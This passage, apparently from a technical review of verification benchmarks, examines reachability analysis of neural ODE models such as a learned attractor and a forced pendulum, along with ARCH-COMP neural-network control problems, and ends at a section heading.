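One can use this to write a specification whose answer is known in advance. For trajectories that start in the parallelogram, the outputs at t = 10 must lie within ±0.18 and ±0.10, because the plant's half-widths are 0.135 and 0.050. Lowering the first limit to 0.09 makes the property false, since some trajectory of the network must reach at least 0.094. Abate and colleagues recommend pairs like this for limiting a tool's error. The network's rest point is at about (0.0005, −0.0010), so a specification should not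 require convergence to exactly zero.

The misprint is easy to miss because neither the file format nor the simulation scripts depend on the printed matrices. But anyone who types in the matrices from the 2018 paper gets a network on which a sound tool will correctly find that the outputs escape. Computing the two eigenvalues takes a minute, and a proposer can do the same check on the final proofs of any paper that prints weights.

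### First attempts, 2018 to 2022

The two tools that failed on the 2018 networks were Flow* and C2E2, which builds enclosures around simulated trajectories. Stiffness, which Musau and Johnson mention as a general difficulty for such tools, is unlikely to explain the failure on the attractor. The attractor's fastest rate near the origin is 0.3 per second, so the motion there does not force a solver to take very short steps.

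Four years later, a group that included both of them returned to the problem in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022). The paper presented NNVODE, an extension of NNV that uses zonotope methods from CORA to handle nonlinear neural ODEs. The group compared NNVODE with three other tools on the attractor, with an uncertainty of 0.01 in the starting state and a two-hour limit per run.

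| Time horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | timeout | 13.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 2.5 s | timeout | 42.4 s | 5.6 s | 6.6 s |
| 10 s | timeout | 140.2 s | 28.4 s | 7.5 s |

GoTube guarantees only with a chosen probability that its sets contain the true reachable set. This is an easier problem, yet GoTube took the longest of the three tools that finished. NNVODE and JuliaReach took similar times on the two shorter horizons, but NNVODE was almost four times as fast on the longest. However, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that JuliaReach's enclosures were smaller on this problem and most of their others. They tried only three to five settings for each tool, so modest differences in time are weak evidence that one tool is faster.

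Two sound tools could now routinely solve the problem, which had previously been unsolved. Flow* still failed on it, as it did on every nonlinear neural ODE in the comparison. Neither the comparison nor the 2018 proposal specified a property to prove, so these times are for computing an enclosure, not for verifying a property.

### Fast boxes: the mixed-monotonicity study

In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) later examined whether a method that needs much less computation would give tight enough bounds on the attractor. Their method uses boxes and a property called mixed monotonicity. It tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and these bounds obey their own differential equation, which has twice as many variables as the original.

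For example, the rate of change of the first output, y₁, contains the term −1.20 tanh(h₁), which falls as h₁ rises. The lower bound on y₁ must therefore use the upper bound on h₁, and the upper bound on y₁ must use the lower bound on h₁. For a term with a positive weight, the lower bound uses the lower bound and the upper uses the upper. Once every term has the right pairing, an ordinary numerical solver integrates all the bounds in a single run.

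Some systems have rates that rise with a variable in one region and fall with it in another. For these systems, the method must add a correction that restores a constant sign, which loosens the bounds. The attractor network is a favourable case for the method because it never needs this correction. Since tanh always increases, each influence has the same sign as its weight.

Sayed and colleagues implemented this in TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability, and compared it with CORA and NNV 2.0 at t = 2 s. The sizes below are relative scores for the enclosure's projections onto three pairs of variables, where a smaller score means a tighter enclosure.

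| Method | Variables 1–2 | Variables 3–4 | Variables 4–5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole starting set | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 13.2 s |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 109.1 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 | 12.0 s |
| TIRA, mixed monotonicity | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.83 s |

The boundary variant relies on the fact that trajectories of such an equation cannot cross, so the boundary of the starting set becomes the boundary of the reachable set. Enclosing only the faces of the starting box gave CORA somewhat tighter results but took eight times as long. It gave TIRA no improvement on this problem. Restarting TIRA's method at intermediate times took 25 s and produced the same sizes.

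TIRA was tighter than NNV 2.0 and looser than CORA in all three projections. Sayed and colleagues describe TIRA as 131 times faster than CORA, but that figure is for CORA's slow boundary variant, and TIRA is 16 times faster than CORA's ordinary method. The result also depends on the system. On a two-dimensional spiral, whose motion rotates the starting box, TIRA scored 24.6 and CORA scored 1.6.

### TNODEV and the first verdicts

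A loose but fast method is more useful if the tool can split the starting set and try again. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) built the verifier *TNODEV* around this idea. It first simulates from the corners, the centre and random points of the starting box, and returns "falsified" if any run violates the property. Otherwise, it encloses the reachable set and checks whether the enclosure lies inside a safe box at the final time. If this check fails, it halves the starting box along one variable and repeats the procedure on each half, for up to 5,000 rounds or two hours.

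They report these sizes and times for a single enclosure of the attractor network, without splitting. The size is the side length of a five-dimensional cube with the same volume as the enclosure. The starting box has side length 0.020.

| Tool | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| CORA | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

The size for NNV 2.0 is that of a box around its star set, because exact volumes take a lot of computation in higher dimensions. The star set may be considerably smaller than the box, so the table does not show that TNODEV is tighter than NNV 2.0. The size for CORA is the volume of the zonotope itself.

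None of the three is close to the true value. A small set's volume changes at a relative rate equal to the trace of the equation's Jacobian. Integrating this rate along the trajectory from the centre of the starting box gives a true volume of about 0.012 after 2 s. The reachable set is thin and slanted, so even a modest overestimate in its thin directions multiplies the computed volume.

TNODEV's time of 0.32 s may leave out one step. Before the method can build the equation for the bounds, it needs a rough enclosure of the whole motion, which it gets from CORA. Sayed and colleagues don't include this step when they list what takes time in a call. The full verification runs also suggest that the 0.32 s is incomplete. The quickest run made nine calls in 34.5 s, or almost 4 s per call, although the initial simulations account for some of this.

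All three of TNODEV's rules for choosing where to split led to the verdict "safe".

| Rule for choosing the variable to halve | Rounds | Final pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 17 | 9 | 53.78 s |
| Width times largest possible influence | 9 | 5 | 34.50 s |
| Estimated effect on the enclosure's size | 3 | 2 | 53.78 s |

The second rule probably benefits from the network's structure. All five variables start with the same width, so the first rule does not distinguish between them and may split the two outputs. No neuron receives a signal from the outputs, so halving their range does not tighten the rest of the enclosure. The third rule finds the best split but must compute five extra enclosures to choose it.

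These appear to be the first published verdicts on the attractor network. They are valid only up to the error of the numerical solver that integrates the bounds, because TNODEV does not enclose that error. A more serious problem is that the whole starting box lies far from the plane on which the network imitates the plant. The box's centre has outputs (0, −0.586) and hidden states (0.80, 0.52, 0.70), but the starting condition for those outputs requires hidden states of about (0.06, −0.11, −0.07), and the box has a half-width of only 0.01.

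The network itself is the right one. Integrating it from the centre of the box for 2 s with the original B gives (−1.26, −0.64, −0.73, 0.36, 2.42), almost exactly the middle of the safe set. But the outputs' distance from the origin grows from 0.59 to 1.42 during the run. If the run continues, they settle near (−1.6, −2.2). The 2025 plots show outputs in the same region at t = 2 s.

The comparison still has some value as a test of tools on a five-variable nonlinear equation. However, the "safe" verdict applies to states that the network never enters when it starts as Trischler and D'Eleuterio prescribe, and the plant's exact rectangle cannot be used to check enclosures that start that way.

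## Building a benchmark from a learned forced pendulum

In the second problem from 2018, an outside signal drives the system. The plant is a pendulum with friction and a motor at its pivot, and its equation is

ml²φ'' + vφ' + mgl sin φ = I(t).

Here φ is the angle from the hanging position in radians, and I(t) is the motor's torque in newton metres (N·m). The mass m is 2 kg, the length l is 1 m and the friction coefficient v is 1 kg m²/s. With g = 9.8 m/s², dividing by ml² gives

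φ'' = −9.8 sin φ − 0.5φ' + 0.5 I(t).

Small swings have a period of about 2 s, and without a torque they shrink by about 40% per period. Unlike the attractor's plant, the pendulum has no exact formula for its motion under an arbitrary torque, so the benchmark's proposer needs other ways to determine the correct result and check a tool's output against it.

### The five-neuron network

Delgado, Kambhampati and Warwick (1995), in *Dynamic recurrent neural network for system identification and control*, trained the network as part of a control scheme for a robot arm with one joint, which obeys the same equation. They treated the arm as a black box and used only its torque and its angle. Their network is a CTRNN with one extra term for the torque:

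u' = −u/τ + W tanh(u) + ΓI(t).

The vector Γ holds one input weight per neuron, so the torque affects each neuron with a different strength. There are no biases, and the state of neuron 1 is the network's value for the angle. Musau and Johnson print these parameters:

| Neuron | Weights from neurons 1 to 5 (row of W) | Input weight (Γ) | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4684, −2.4994, 0.4211, −0.2848, 0.1995 | −0.0050 | −0.0097 |
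| 2 | 1.3615, 0.0642, 0.0413, −1.8925, −1.6608 | −0.2111 | −0.0065 |
| 3 | −0.8185, −0.9241, −0.0743, −0.1264, 0.1484 | 0.1689 | 0.0171 |
| 4 | −0.3257, 1.2319, −1.0997, 0.2192, −0.8547 | 0.0645 | −0.0097 |
| 5 | −1.2444, 0.4396, −0.5466, 1.7342, −0.5953 | −0.0413 | 0.0025 |

This time the copy is good. The only difference from the 1995 table is one weight, which was −2.4995 there.

To train the network, Delgado and colleagues repeatedly drove a simulated arm with random noise for 20 s and adjusted the weights with a "chemotaxis" algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that reduce the error. The final root mean square error over the 20 s was 0.0064 rad, for a motion in which the arm stayed within about 0.4 rad (23 degrees) of its hanging position.

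The weights reflect some of the physics. A torque changes the pendulum's acceleration first and its angle only later, so the input weight of neuron 1 is almost zero. Near the hanging position, the pendulum's eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 3.12i, where the real part is the rate of decay and the imaginary part is the frequency in radians per second. The network has a similar pair at −0.226 ± 3.148i, so its swings have the right frequency to within 1% but die out about 10% too slowly. Its other three eigenvalues, −0.41 and −2.03 ± 0.18i, correspond to decaying motions that the pendulum does not have.

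### What the printed problem leaves out

The 2018 paper does not contain enough information to run the pendulum problem. Musau and Johnson do not give this network's time constants or activation function, the value of g, or the method for getting the angle from the five neurons.

The 1995 paper gives all four: the time constants are 1, the activation is tanh, the angle is neuron 1 and g is 9.8. The time constants are easy to check, because with τ = 1 the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of W's diagonal entries minus 5, which is −4.9178. The eigenvalues that Delgado and colleagues list have this sum. Using τ = 10⁶ from the attractor problem instead would add 1 to every eigenvalue. The main pair would become 0.774 ± 3.148i, and the model pendulum would swing more and more widely by itself.

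Musau and Johnson also released both models as files for Simulink, Matlab and SpaceEx, a reachability tool. To run, a model file must specify the time constants and the activation function. But their paper gives no starting set, unsafe set or time horizon for a proof about the pendulum, and the 1995 paper had no reason to include them. VeriVITAL's *Neural ODEs*, a later tutorial on the attractor network, at least gives a starting box and a horizon. This may be one reason later work has favoured the attractor. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, for example, included it in their 2022 comparison of tools but left out the pendulum.

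### Encoding the torque

A simulation needs one torque signal. A proof has to cover a whole family of signals, and the proposer must say which family. Musau and Johnson tested their network on signals of the form

I(t) = c₁(π/2) sin(2πt/2.5) + c₂(π/2) sin(2πt/5),

without giving c₁ and c₂. There are two natural ways to turn such signals into a verification problem.

One is an interval, which requires only that the torque stay between −1 and 1 N·m at every moment. It allows any signal within those limits, including constant torques, sinusoids of any frequency, noise and sudden jumps.

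The other is to generate the sinusoid inside the model. Two extra state variables p and q obey

p' = ωq, q' = −ωp,

and the torque is p. If p starts at 0 and q starts at some value c, then p = c sin ωt. Letting c range from 0 to 1 admits sinusoids of one frequency and one phase, with any amplitude up to 1 N·m, and nothing else. To allow any phase as well, the starting set for (p, q) should be a disc of radius 1. A square with sides from −1 to 1 would admit amplitudes up to √2 at its corners.

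This choice strongly affects how far the pendulum can swing. The table gives the largest angle it can reach from rest within 4 s, with a torque of at most 1 N·m. The figures come from the linearised equation, which is accurate enough for swings this small.

| Torques admitted | Largest angle |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.09 rad |
| Sinusoid with a period of 2.5 s, starting at zero | 0.16 rad |
| Any signal within the interval | 0.26 rad |

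The worst signal in the interval is a square wave that reverses about once a second, in time with the pendulum's swing. Given more time, it can drive the pendulum to about 0.41 rad. No sinusoid with a period of 2.5 s drives it that far, because the sinusoid drifts in and out of step with the pendulum.

A property proved for the interval therefore also holds for every sinusoid within the limits, but the reverse does not follow. A violation found with the interval may involve a torque that the real motor never produces. The interval is better when the torque comes from a person, a disturbance or a controller that the model omits, but it is needlessly conservative for a known periodic drive.

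With the interval encoding, a tool has to add new uncertainty at every time step, which for a zonotope means more generators and earlier reduction. A signal generator puts all the uncertainty in the starting set but adds two variables to the system. These variables rotate as in Moore's example, so a tool that stores only boxes will suffer from wrapping. One signal generator is enough for the two-frequency signal above, because the first frequency is twice the second and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ.

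Tools also differ in which uncertain inputs they support. A tool that supports only constant disturbances, as JuliaReach did in the traffic problem, would be solving the easiest of the three problems in the table.

### One complete specification

The following statement contains everything that a participant needs.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Equation | u' = −u + W tanh(u) + ΓI(t), with W and Γ as printed above |
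| Output | y = u₁, the angle in radians |
| Starting set | every neuron between −0.01 and 0.01, independently |
| Torque | I(t) = c sin(2πt/2.5) N·m, with c constant and between 0 and 1 |
| Time horizon | 0 to 4 s |
| Property | y stays between −0.22 and 0.22 at every moment, including between time steps |
| Expected verdict | verified |

The starting set surrounds the state in which all neurons are zero. This is the only network state that certainly corresponds to a pendulum state, which is hanging at rest. For any other angle and velocity, the proposer would have to choose values for five neurons to match two numbers, and Delgado and colleagues give no rule for this.

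The expected verdict again comes from a calculation with the linearised network. From the zero state, the angle peaks at about 0.16 rad, and starting elsewhere in the initial set raises the peak to at most about 0.18 rad. This leaves a margin for the tanh nonlinearity, which has little effect at this amplitude, but proving the verdict requires a sound tool.

Replacing the torque line with "any value between −1 and 1 N·m at every moment" makes the same property false. A torque of −1 N·m for the first second, then 1, −1 and 1 for a second each, takes the network from rest to about 0.27 rad after four seconds, which an ordinary simulation can confirm. The two versions are useful together in a benchmark because a tool that returns the same verdict on both either handles the torque input incorrectly or cannot bound its effect tightly enough.

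### Is the system chaotic?

Musau and Johnson write that their network represents a chaotic system well. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting states grow until the resulting motions are unrelated. If the network behaves this way, the benchmark's reachable set would stretch rapidly however good the tool was.

A driven pendulum can be chaotic, but only with a strong drive. According to the University of Virginia's *Driven Damped Pendulum*, a pendulum making small swings behaves like an ordinary driven oscillator, and chaos appears after a series of period doublings as the drive gets stronger. Drive strength is usually scaled so that a drive of 1 has just enough peak torque to hold the pendulum horizontal. In an example from a mechanics text on LibreTexts, a pendulum driven at 1.05 turns over twice and then settles into a regular motion at the frequency of the drive. Caltech's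 *The Pendulum* shows chaos at 1.09.

Holding this pendulum horizontal takes 19.6 N·m. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, the two sinusoids in the test signal have a combined amplitude of at most π, or 3.14 N·m, which is a drive strength of 0.16. The thresholds depend on friction and frequency, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But a direct argument is available. Take two motions of the pendulum under the same torque, and let e be the difference between their angles and w the difference between their velocities. Measure the distance between them by the square root of

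9.41e² + 0.5ew + w².

As long as both angles stay within 0.4 rad, this distance shrinks at a rate of at least 0.17 per second. The restoring force varies by only 8% over that range, too little to undo the effect of friction. All motions under a given torque therefore converge, so the pendulum is not chaotic in this range.

So the remark is true of the equation but not of the motions used to train the network. There is also no reason to trust the network in the chaotic range. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the first row of W limits the network's angle to about 3.9 rad, plus 0.005 rad for each newton metre of torque. Under a constant torque of 20 N·m, a real pendulum keeps rotating forever, while the network's angle never passes 4 rad.

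### The gap between network and pendulum

A verification result for the network applies to the pendulum only if the difference between the two has a known bound for every state and torque in the specification. In Musau and Johnson's simulations with sinusoidal torques, the two angles differed by at most 2.16 × 10⁻³ rad. These simulations covered only a few signals, and other signals produce larger differences.

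A constant torque of 1 N·m is enough to exceed the maximum gap reported in 2018. The pendulum comes to rest at 0.051 rad and the network at 0.048 rad, a gap of 0.003 rad. For a sinusoidal torque with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, the linearised equations give a settled gap of about 0.011 rad, five times the reported maximum. This roughly agrees with the root mean square error of 0.0069 that Delgado and colleagues reported for a sine-wave test. The 2018 maximum is well below that, so the 2018 tests presumably used much weaker torques. They must also have used a different starting state. The printed one puts the network's angle at −0.0097 rad, so if the pendulum starts at zero, as it did in 1995, the gap is already 0.0097 rad at time zero.

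What would be enough is a limit on the error in the equation itself. Suppose the model works in the pendulum's own coordinates, angle and velocity, so that x' = f(x, I) is the pendulum and z' = N(z, I) is the network. Suppose also that N differs from f by at most ε everywhere in the region of interest. If both start from the same state, the gap z − x changes at the rate

[N(z, I) − f(z, I)] + [f(z, I) − f(x, I)].

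The first bracket is at most ε. The second is at most L times the present gap, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can magnify a difference between two states. Solving for the worst case gives Gronwall's bound:

gap at time t ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

For the pendulum, L is 9.8 if the gap is measured as the sum of the differences in angle and velocity. With ε = 10⁻³, the bound after one second is 1.84. With Euclidean distance, L is 9.81 and the bound is 1.86. An angle error of either size is more than a quarter turn, so the bound is useless even though the equations agree to within a thousandth.

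The trouble is that L counts every change as growth. In a swinging pendulum, much of the change only turns the gap from angle into velocity and back. The logarithmic norm, which Delgado and colleagues call the matrix measure, counts only the rate at which the length of the gap can increase. For the pendulum and Euclidean length it is

−0.25 + √(0.0625 + (1 − 9.8 cos φ)²/4).

Its value is 4.16 at the hanging position and no higher anywhere within 90 degrees of it. This limit holds up to about 140 degrees. Replacing L with 4.16 gives 0.015 after one second, which is more than a hundred times better.

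Even this is pessimistic, because it depends on how length is measured. Delgado and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested the network's stability with a matrix measure. The measure could only show that the real parts of the eigenvalues lie between −5.89 and 4.02, although the largest real part is −0.226. With the distance from the previous section, which suits the pendulum, the gap between two motions shrinks. If the equation has an error of 10⁻³, the angle gap then stays below 0.006 rad for all time, provided both motions stay within 0.4 rad.

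None of these bounds applies directly to the 2018 network. It has five states instead of two, and the derivative of its angle depends on all five, so there is no N(z, I) to compare with f point by point. The attractor network avoids this problem because it reduces to an equation in the plant's two variables. Someone proposing a benchmark who wants verification results that also hold for the pendulum would do better to train a feedforward network on angle, velocity and torque, and use it as the right-hand side of the differential equation.

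### Certifying the model error

Several groups have found ways to prove that ε holds everywhere. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network on a known equation, have a solver search for any state at which the error exceeds ε, and retrain the network on the counterexamples until the solver proves that there are none. They then verify

x' = N(x) + d, with every entry of d between −ε and ε.

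The disturbance d may vary arbitrarily over time, so the interval encoding applies again, this time to the model error instead of the torque. While a trajectory of the original system remains in the certified region, it is also a trajectory of the network with this disturbance, so if the network with its disturbance is safe, the original system is too.

This avoids Gronwall's bound because the reachability tool computes how the error spreads. It even covers equations such as y' = √x, which have no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. However, the reachability problem becomes harder, and *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) identifies this step as the bottleneck. At the time, its authors knew of no reachability method made for neural ODEs with such a disturbance, so they translated the networks into forms that general tools accept.

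The search for counterexamples was also slow, because the solver, dReal, has to handle the plant's nonlinear terms and the network together. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, separate the two. They divide the region into boxes and replace the plant's equation in each box with a linear function and a guaranteed error term. Marabou, a verifier that handles only networks, then compares the network with that linear function. If the error term is too large, or if a counterexample does not violate the limit for the true equation, they split the box and try again.

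The table shows some of their results for networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The limit for dReal was one hour.

| System | State variables | Certified ε | New method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.3 s | timeout |
| Sine system | 2 | 0.02 | 69.1 s | timeout |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 48.8 s | timeout |
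| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.5 s | timeout |

They also certified a spacecraft model with five states and two control inputs in 95 s. A pendulum with a torque has three inputs and one sine term, so in theory it is no harder than the steam governor. The size of ε is more of a concern. The calculation above assumed 10⁻³, but an error of 0.02, as in the sine system, would allow an angle gap of more than 0.1 rad, a large part of the 0.4 rad over which the bound is valid.

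One of their experiments shows why a sampled error is not enough. They trained a network to predict 50 successive states of a system with two variables, and its mean squared error on the validation data was 0.002. With ε = 0.1, the method certified 99.03% of the starting states but found 29 violations. These came from just two starting states, which a random test could easily have missed. Both were near a corner of the region, where training data tends to be sparse.

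Work under similar names sometimes bounds an error other than the one between a network and the plant it models. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises a bound, published with Meyer and Ghazel in 2025, on the difference between a neural ODE and a residual network with one block. The block adds the network's output to its input, which amounts to one coarse time step of the neural ODE. A tool can verify whichever model is easier and enlarge the result by the bound to get a verdict on the other. Sayed reports a bound about 16 million times smaller than the best earlier one, which suggests that the earlier one was of little practical use. But both models are networks, and the bound does not relate either to a plant. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) certifies a network that represents the reachable set itself,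 also without a learned plant.

All these methods that certify a plant model need some knowledge of the plant. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that their method needs only linear functions that bound the plant's equation, not the equation itself, and that these functions can be constructed from a Lipschitz constant and measured values. This would be impractical for the pendulum. With a Lipschitz constant near 10, a measurement determines the equation to within 10⁻³ only for states within about 10⁻⁴ of the measured one. Covering angles up to 0.4 rad and the corresponding velocities would take about 50 million measurements, even for a single torque.

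When there is no equation for the real system, researchers usually make an assumption about the learned model's error. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use learned models to plan robot motions for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block, where an analytical model is hard to write down. They allow for modelling error by starting each prediction from a small box of states around the estimated one. Their enclosures are sound for the learned model and cover the real block if the box is large enough, but the calculation cannot establish that it is.

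### Cruise control with two learned plants

Replacing a plant with a network also changes how long the verification takes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried this in 2022 on the cruise control problem from ARCH-COMP. They trained two neural ODEs, one linear and one nonlinear, on simulated data from the original plant, and ran all three plants with the same neural network controller and starting set.

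| Plant | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 s | safe |
| Original equations | 14.9 s | safe |
| Nonlinear neural ODE | 998.7 s | safe |

The linear model was 17 times faster than the original plant and the nonlinear model was 67 times slower, so a learned plant saves time only if it is also simpler than the one it replaces. The three reachable sets looked similar, though the original plant's was the smallest and the linear model's the largest.

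The learned plants evidently behave like the original for this one starting set, but the agreement does not show that they can stand in for it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put no bound on the error of either model, and a larger reachable set does not have to contain the smaller one. Only the 14.9 s run on the original system's own equations shows that the original system is safe.

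## Choosing problems with a neural network controller

The cruise control problem is one of twelve in the 2026 edition of AINNCS, the ARCH-COMP category for controlled systems. In all twelve, the plant has known equations and a feedforward network computes its inputs. Sasaki and colleagues give the equations, starting sets and specifications. The developers of a tool called POLAR listed the sizes of the TORA, pendulum and airplane networks in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022).

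| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Control period | Horizon | Property | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 ReLU | 0.1 s | 5 s | keep a safe distance | little, a first test |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 100 ReLU; two networks of 3 × 20 | 1 s; 0.5 s | 20 s; 5 s | stay in a box; reach a box | rotating motion |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 ReLU | 0.2 s | 10 s | reach a box | late arrival at the goal |
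| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks of 5 × 20 ReLU | 1 s | 10 s | stay out of a zone | switching networks, pilot's choices |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 ReLU | 0.05 s | 1 s | stay in a band from 0.5 s on | thin margin |
| Double pendulum | 4 | two networks of 2 × 25 ReLU | 0.05 s; 0.02 s | 1 s; 0.4 s | stay in a box | strong nonlinearity, large starting set |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 ReLU | 0.1 s | 2 s | stay in a box | dimension, in principle |
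| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 0.1 s | 3 s | avoid a box | cubic equations |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 0.1 s | 5 s | climb to a height and stay | six uncertain coordinates |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 tanh | 1 s | 40 s | obey a speed limit that depends on distance | almost no slack at the start |
| Navigation | 4 | two networks of 2 × 64 ReLU | 0.2 s | 6 s | avoid an obstacle, then reach a goal | depends on the training |
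| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 10 s | settle within ±0.001 | 500 readings of the state |

### What each problem adds

The cruise control problem is the easiest. The car in front brakes at about 2 m/s², and the car behind must stay back at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 s. In the worst initial state, the gap is 79 m. If the car behind held its speed of 30.2 m/s, the gap after 5 s would still be about 67 m, and the required distance would be 52 m. Any controller that does not speed the car up much satisfies the property, so the problem mainly tests whether a tool can load a model and run it.

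In TORA (translational oscillations by a rotational actuator), a cart on a spring carries a weight on an arm, and the controller turns the arm to damp the cart's oscillation. Without the weight, the cart's equations are x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁, which is Moore's rotating example. The weight changes the second equation by at most 0.1. In 20 s the state circles the origin about three times, so the wrapping effect can build up.

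The unicycle is a simple car that must reach a small box with the right heading and speed. JuliaReach's developers saw in simulations that it gets there only at the last moment, so the enclosure must still be tight after 50 control steps.

VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, is the only discrete-time problem and the only one whose controller has several networks. It has nine, one for each advisory, such as "do not descend", that the system may have given a second earlier. The network for that previous advisory scores all nine advisories, and the one with the best score becomes the new advisory. The pilot then picks one of up to three accelerations. The aircraft starts about 130 ft above an intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. It must stay more than 100 ft away vertically.

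Once the network advises against descending, the outcome follows from simple arithmetic. If the pilot applies the middle acceleration, 9.4 ft/s², from the first second, the closest approach from the worst starting height is about 103 ft at an initial vertical speed of 22.5 ft/s and 95 ft at 25.5 ft/s. The published verdicts for this strategy change from verified to falsified between the same two speeds. The reports give the advised climb rates as 1500 and 2500 ft/s, which is faster than sound, so the intended unit must be feet per minute. The unit matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with the advice.

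The airplane and the quadrotor both have 12 state variables, but only the quadrotor tests how well a tool handles that many. The airplane's property is false, and one simulation is enough to show it. At the corner of the starting set where every uncertain quantity equals 1, the airplane is already moving sideways at 1.27 units per second, and the permitted band ends at 1. JuliaReach showed that it leaves the band within 0.7 s. The quadrotor's property is true, and its position and velocity are each uncertain by ±0.4 in three directions. CROWN-Reach had to split that starting set into 1,024 pieces.

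In the attitude control problem, a rigid body with cubic equations of motion must avoid a box of unsafe states, starting from a set only 0.01 wide in each of six coordinates. In the cart-pole problem, the position and angle start anywhere within ±0.1 and must be within ±0.001 after 8 s. A tool's enclosure of the possible states therefore has to shrink by a factor of 100 over 400 readings of the state, although each reading adds some overestimation.

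### The single pendulum in full

The pendulum in this problem is inverted: its angle θ is zero when it points straight up, and gravity pulls it away from there. The equation is

θ'' = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ')/(mL²),

where T is the motor's torque. With m = 0.5, L = 0.5, g = 1 and no friction, it becomes

θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The network reads θ and θ' every 0.05 s and sets T. At the start, θ is between 1 and 1.175 rad and θ' is between 0 and 0.2 rad/s. The property is that θ stays between 0 (upright) and 1 rad from t = 0.5 s to t = 1 s, so the controller has half a second to bring the pendulum below 1 rad.

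The hardest start is θ = 1.175 and θ' = 0.2, where the pendulum leans furthest and is still falling. A constant torque would have to be about −0.50 to bring it to 1 rad in time, but the same torque would carry a pendulum that starts at rest at θ = 1 past upright before t = 0.9, so no constant torque works for the whole starting set. The network must apply less torque when the pendulum leans less. A tool that keeps only the range of the torque loses this dependence on the state, which is what makes the property true. Several tools compensate by splitting the starting set.

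The starting set used to be slightly larger. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists angles up to 1.2 rad, and all three tools that year showed that the property was false. From the corner of that set at θ = 1.2 and θ' = 0.2, the pendulum needs a constant torque of about −0.53, roughly 5% more than from θ = 1.175, and the network evidently does not supply the equivalent. JuliaReach found the violation within eleven control periods, just after 0.5 s.

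The old and new versions differ by 0.025 rad in one bound, and only one version is true. They would make a good example of the pairs that Abate and colleagues recommend for limiting a tool's error, but the competition replaced the old version instead of keeping both.

### The docking problem in full

In this problem a spacecraft of mass m = 12 kg approaches another that stays passive. (The docking problem in the nonlinear category is a different one, without a network.) The position (x, y) of the active craft relative to the passive one follows

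x'' = 3n²x + 2ny' + u₁/m

y'' = −2nx' + u₂/m,

where n = 0.001027 rad/s is the rate at which the pair orbits the Earth, and u₁ and u₂ are the thrusts. The plant is linear. The network sets the thrusts once a second for 40 s. At the start, x and y are each between 70 and 106 m, and each velocity is between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The craft must slow down as it gets closer:

√(x'² + y'²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

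No tool has verified this problem as stated. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear specification, the only one in the set, since the plant and the controller are fairly simple.

Another possible cause is the small slack in the speed limit. At the corner x = y = 70 with both velocities at their limit, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the permitted speed is 0.403 m/s, which leaves a slack of 0.007 m/s, less than 2%. If the craft heads straight for its target from there with the engines off, the permitted speed falls faster than the actual speed, and the craft breaks the limit after about 11 s. So the controller has to brake, and the tool has to prove that it brakes enough for every state near that corner. If the craft coasts through the first second, a bound on each thrust that is 0.06 N too loose would be enough to use up the slack in the tool's analysis.

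The reported results fit this explanation better. CORA's developers write that their reachable set "explodes over time", which is unrelated to the form of the property. JuliaReach can prove the same nonlinear property when the starting velocities are half as large. Halving them lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s, which is below the constant term of 0.2, and increases the slack at the corner to 0.205 m/s, 28 times what it was.

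The velocity range would therefore be a good difficulty parameter. JuliaReach's developers have in effect already used the starting set this way. In 2022, the largest set they could verify had positions from 87 to 89 m and velocities within ±0.01 m/s. By 2024, they could verify the full range of positions with velocities within ±0.14 m/s, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). The official verdict was "unknown" in both years, although the second set has about 64,000 times the volume of the first.

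### How the controllers were trained

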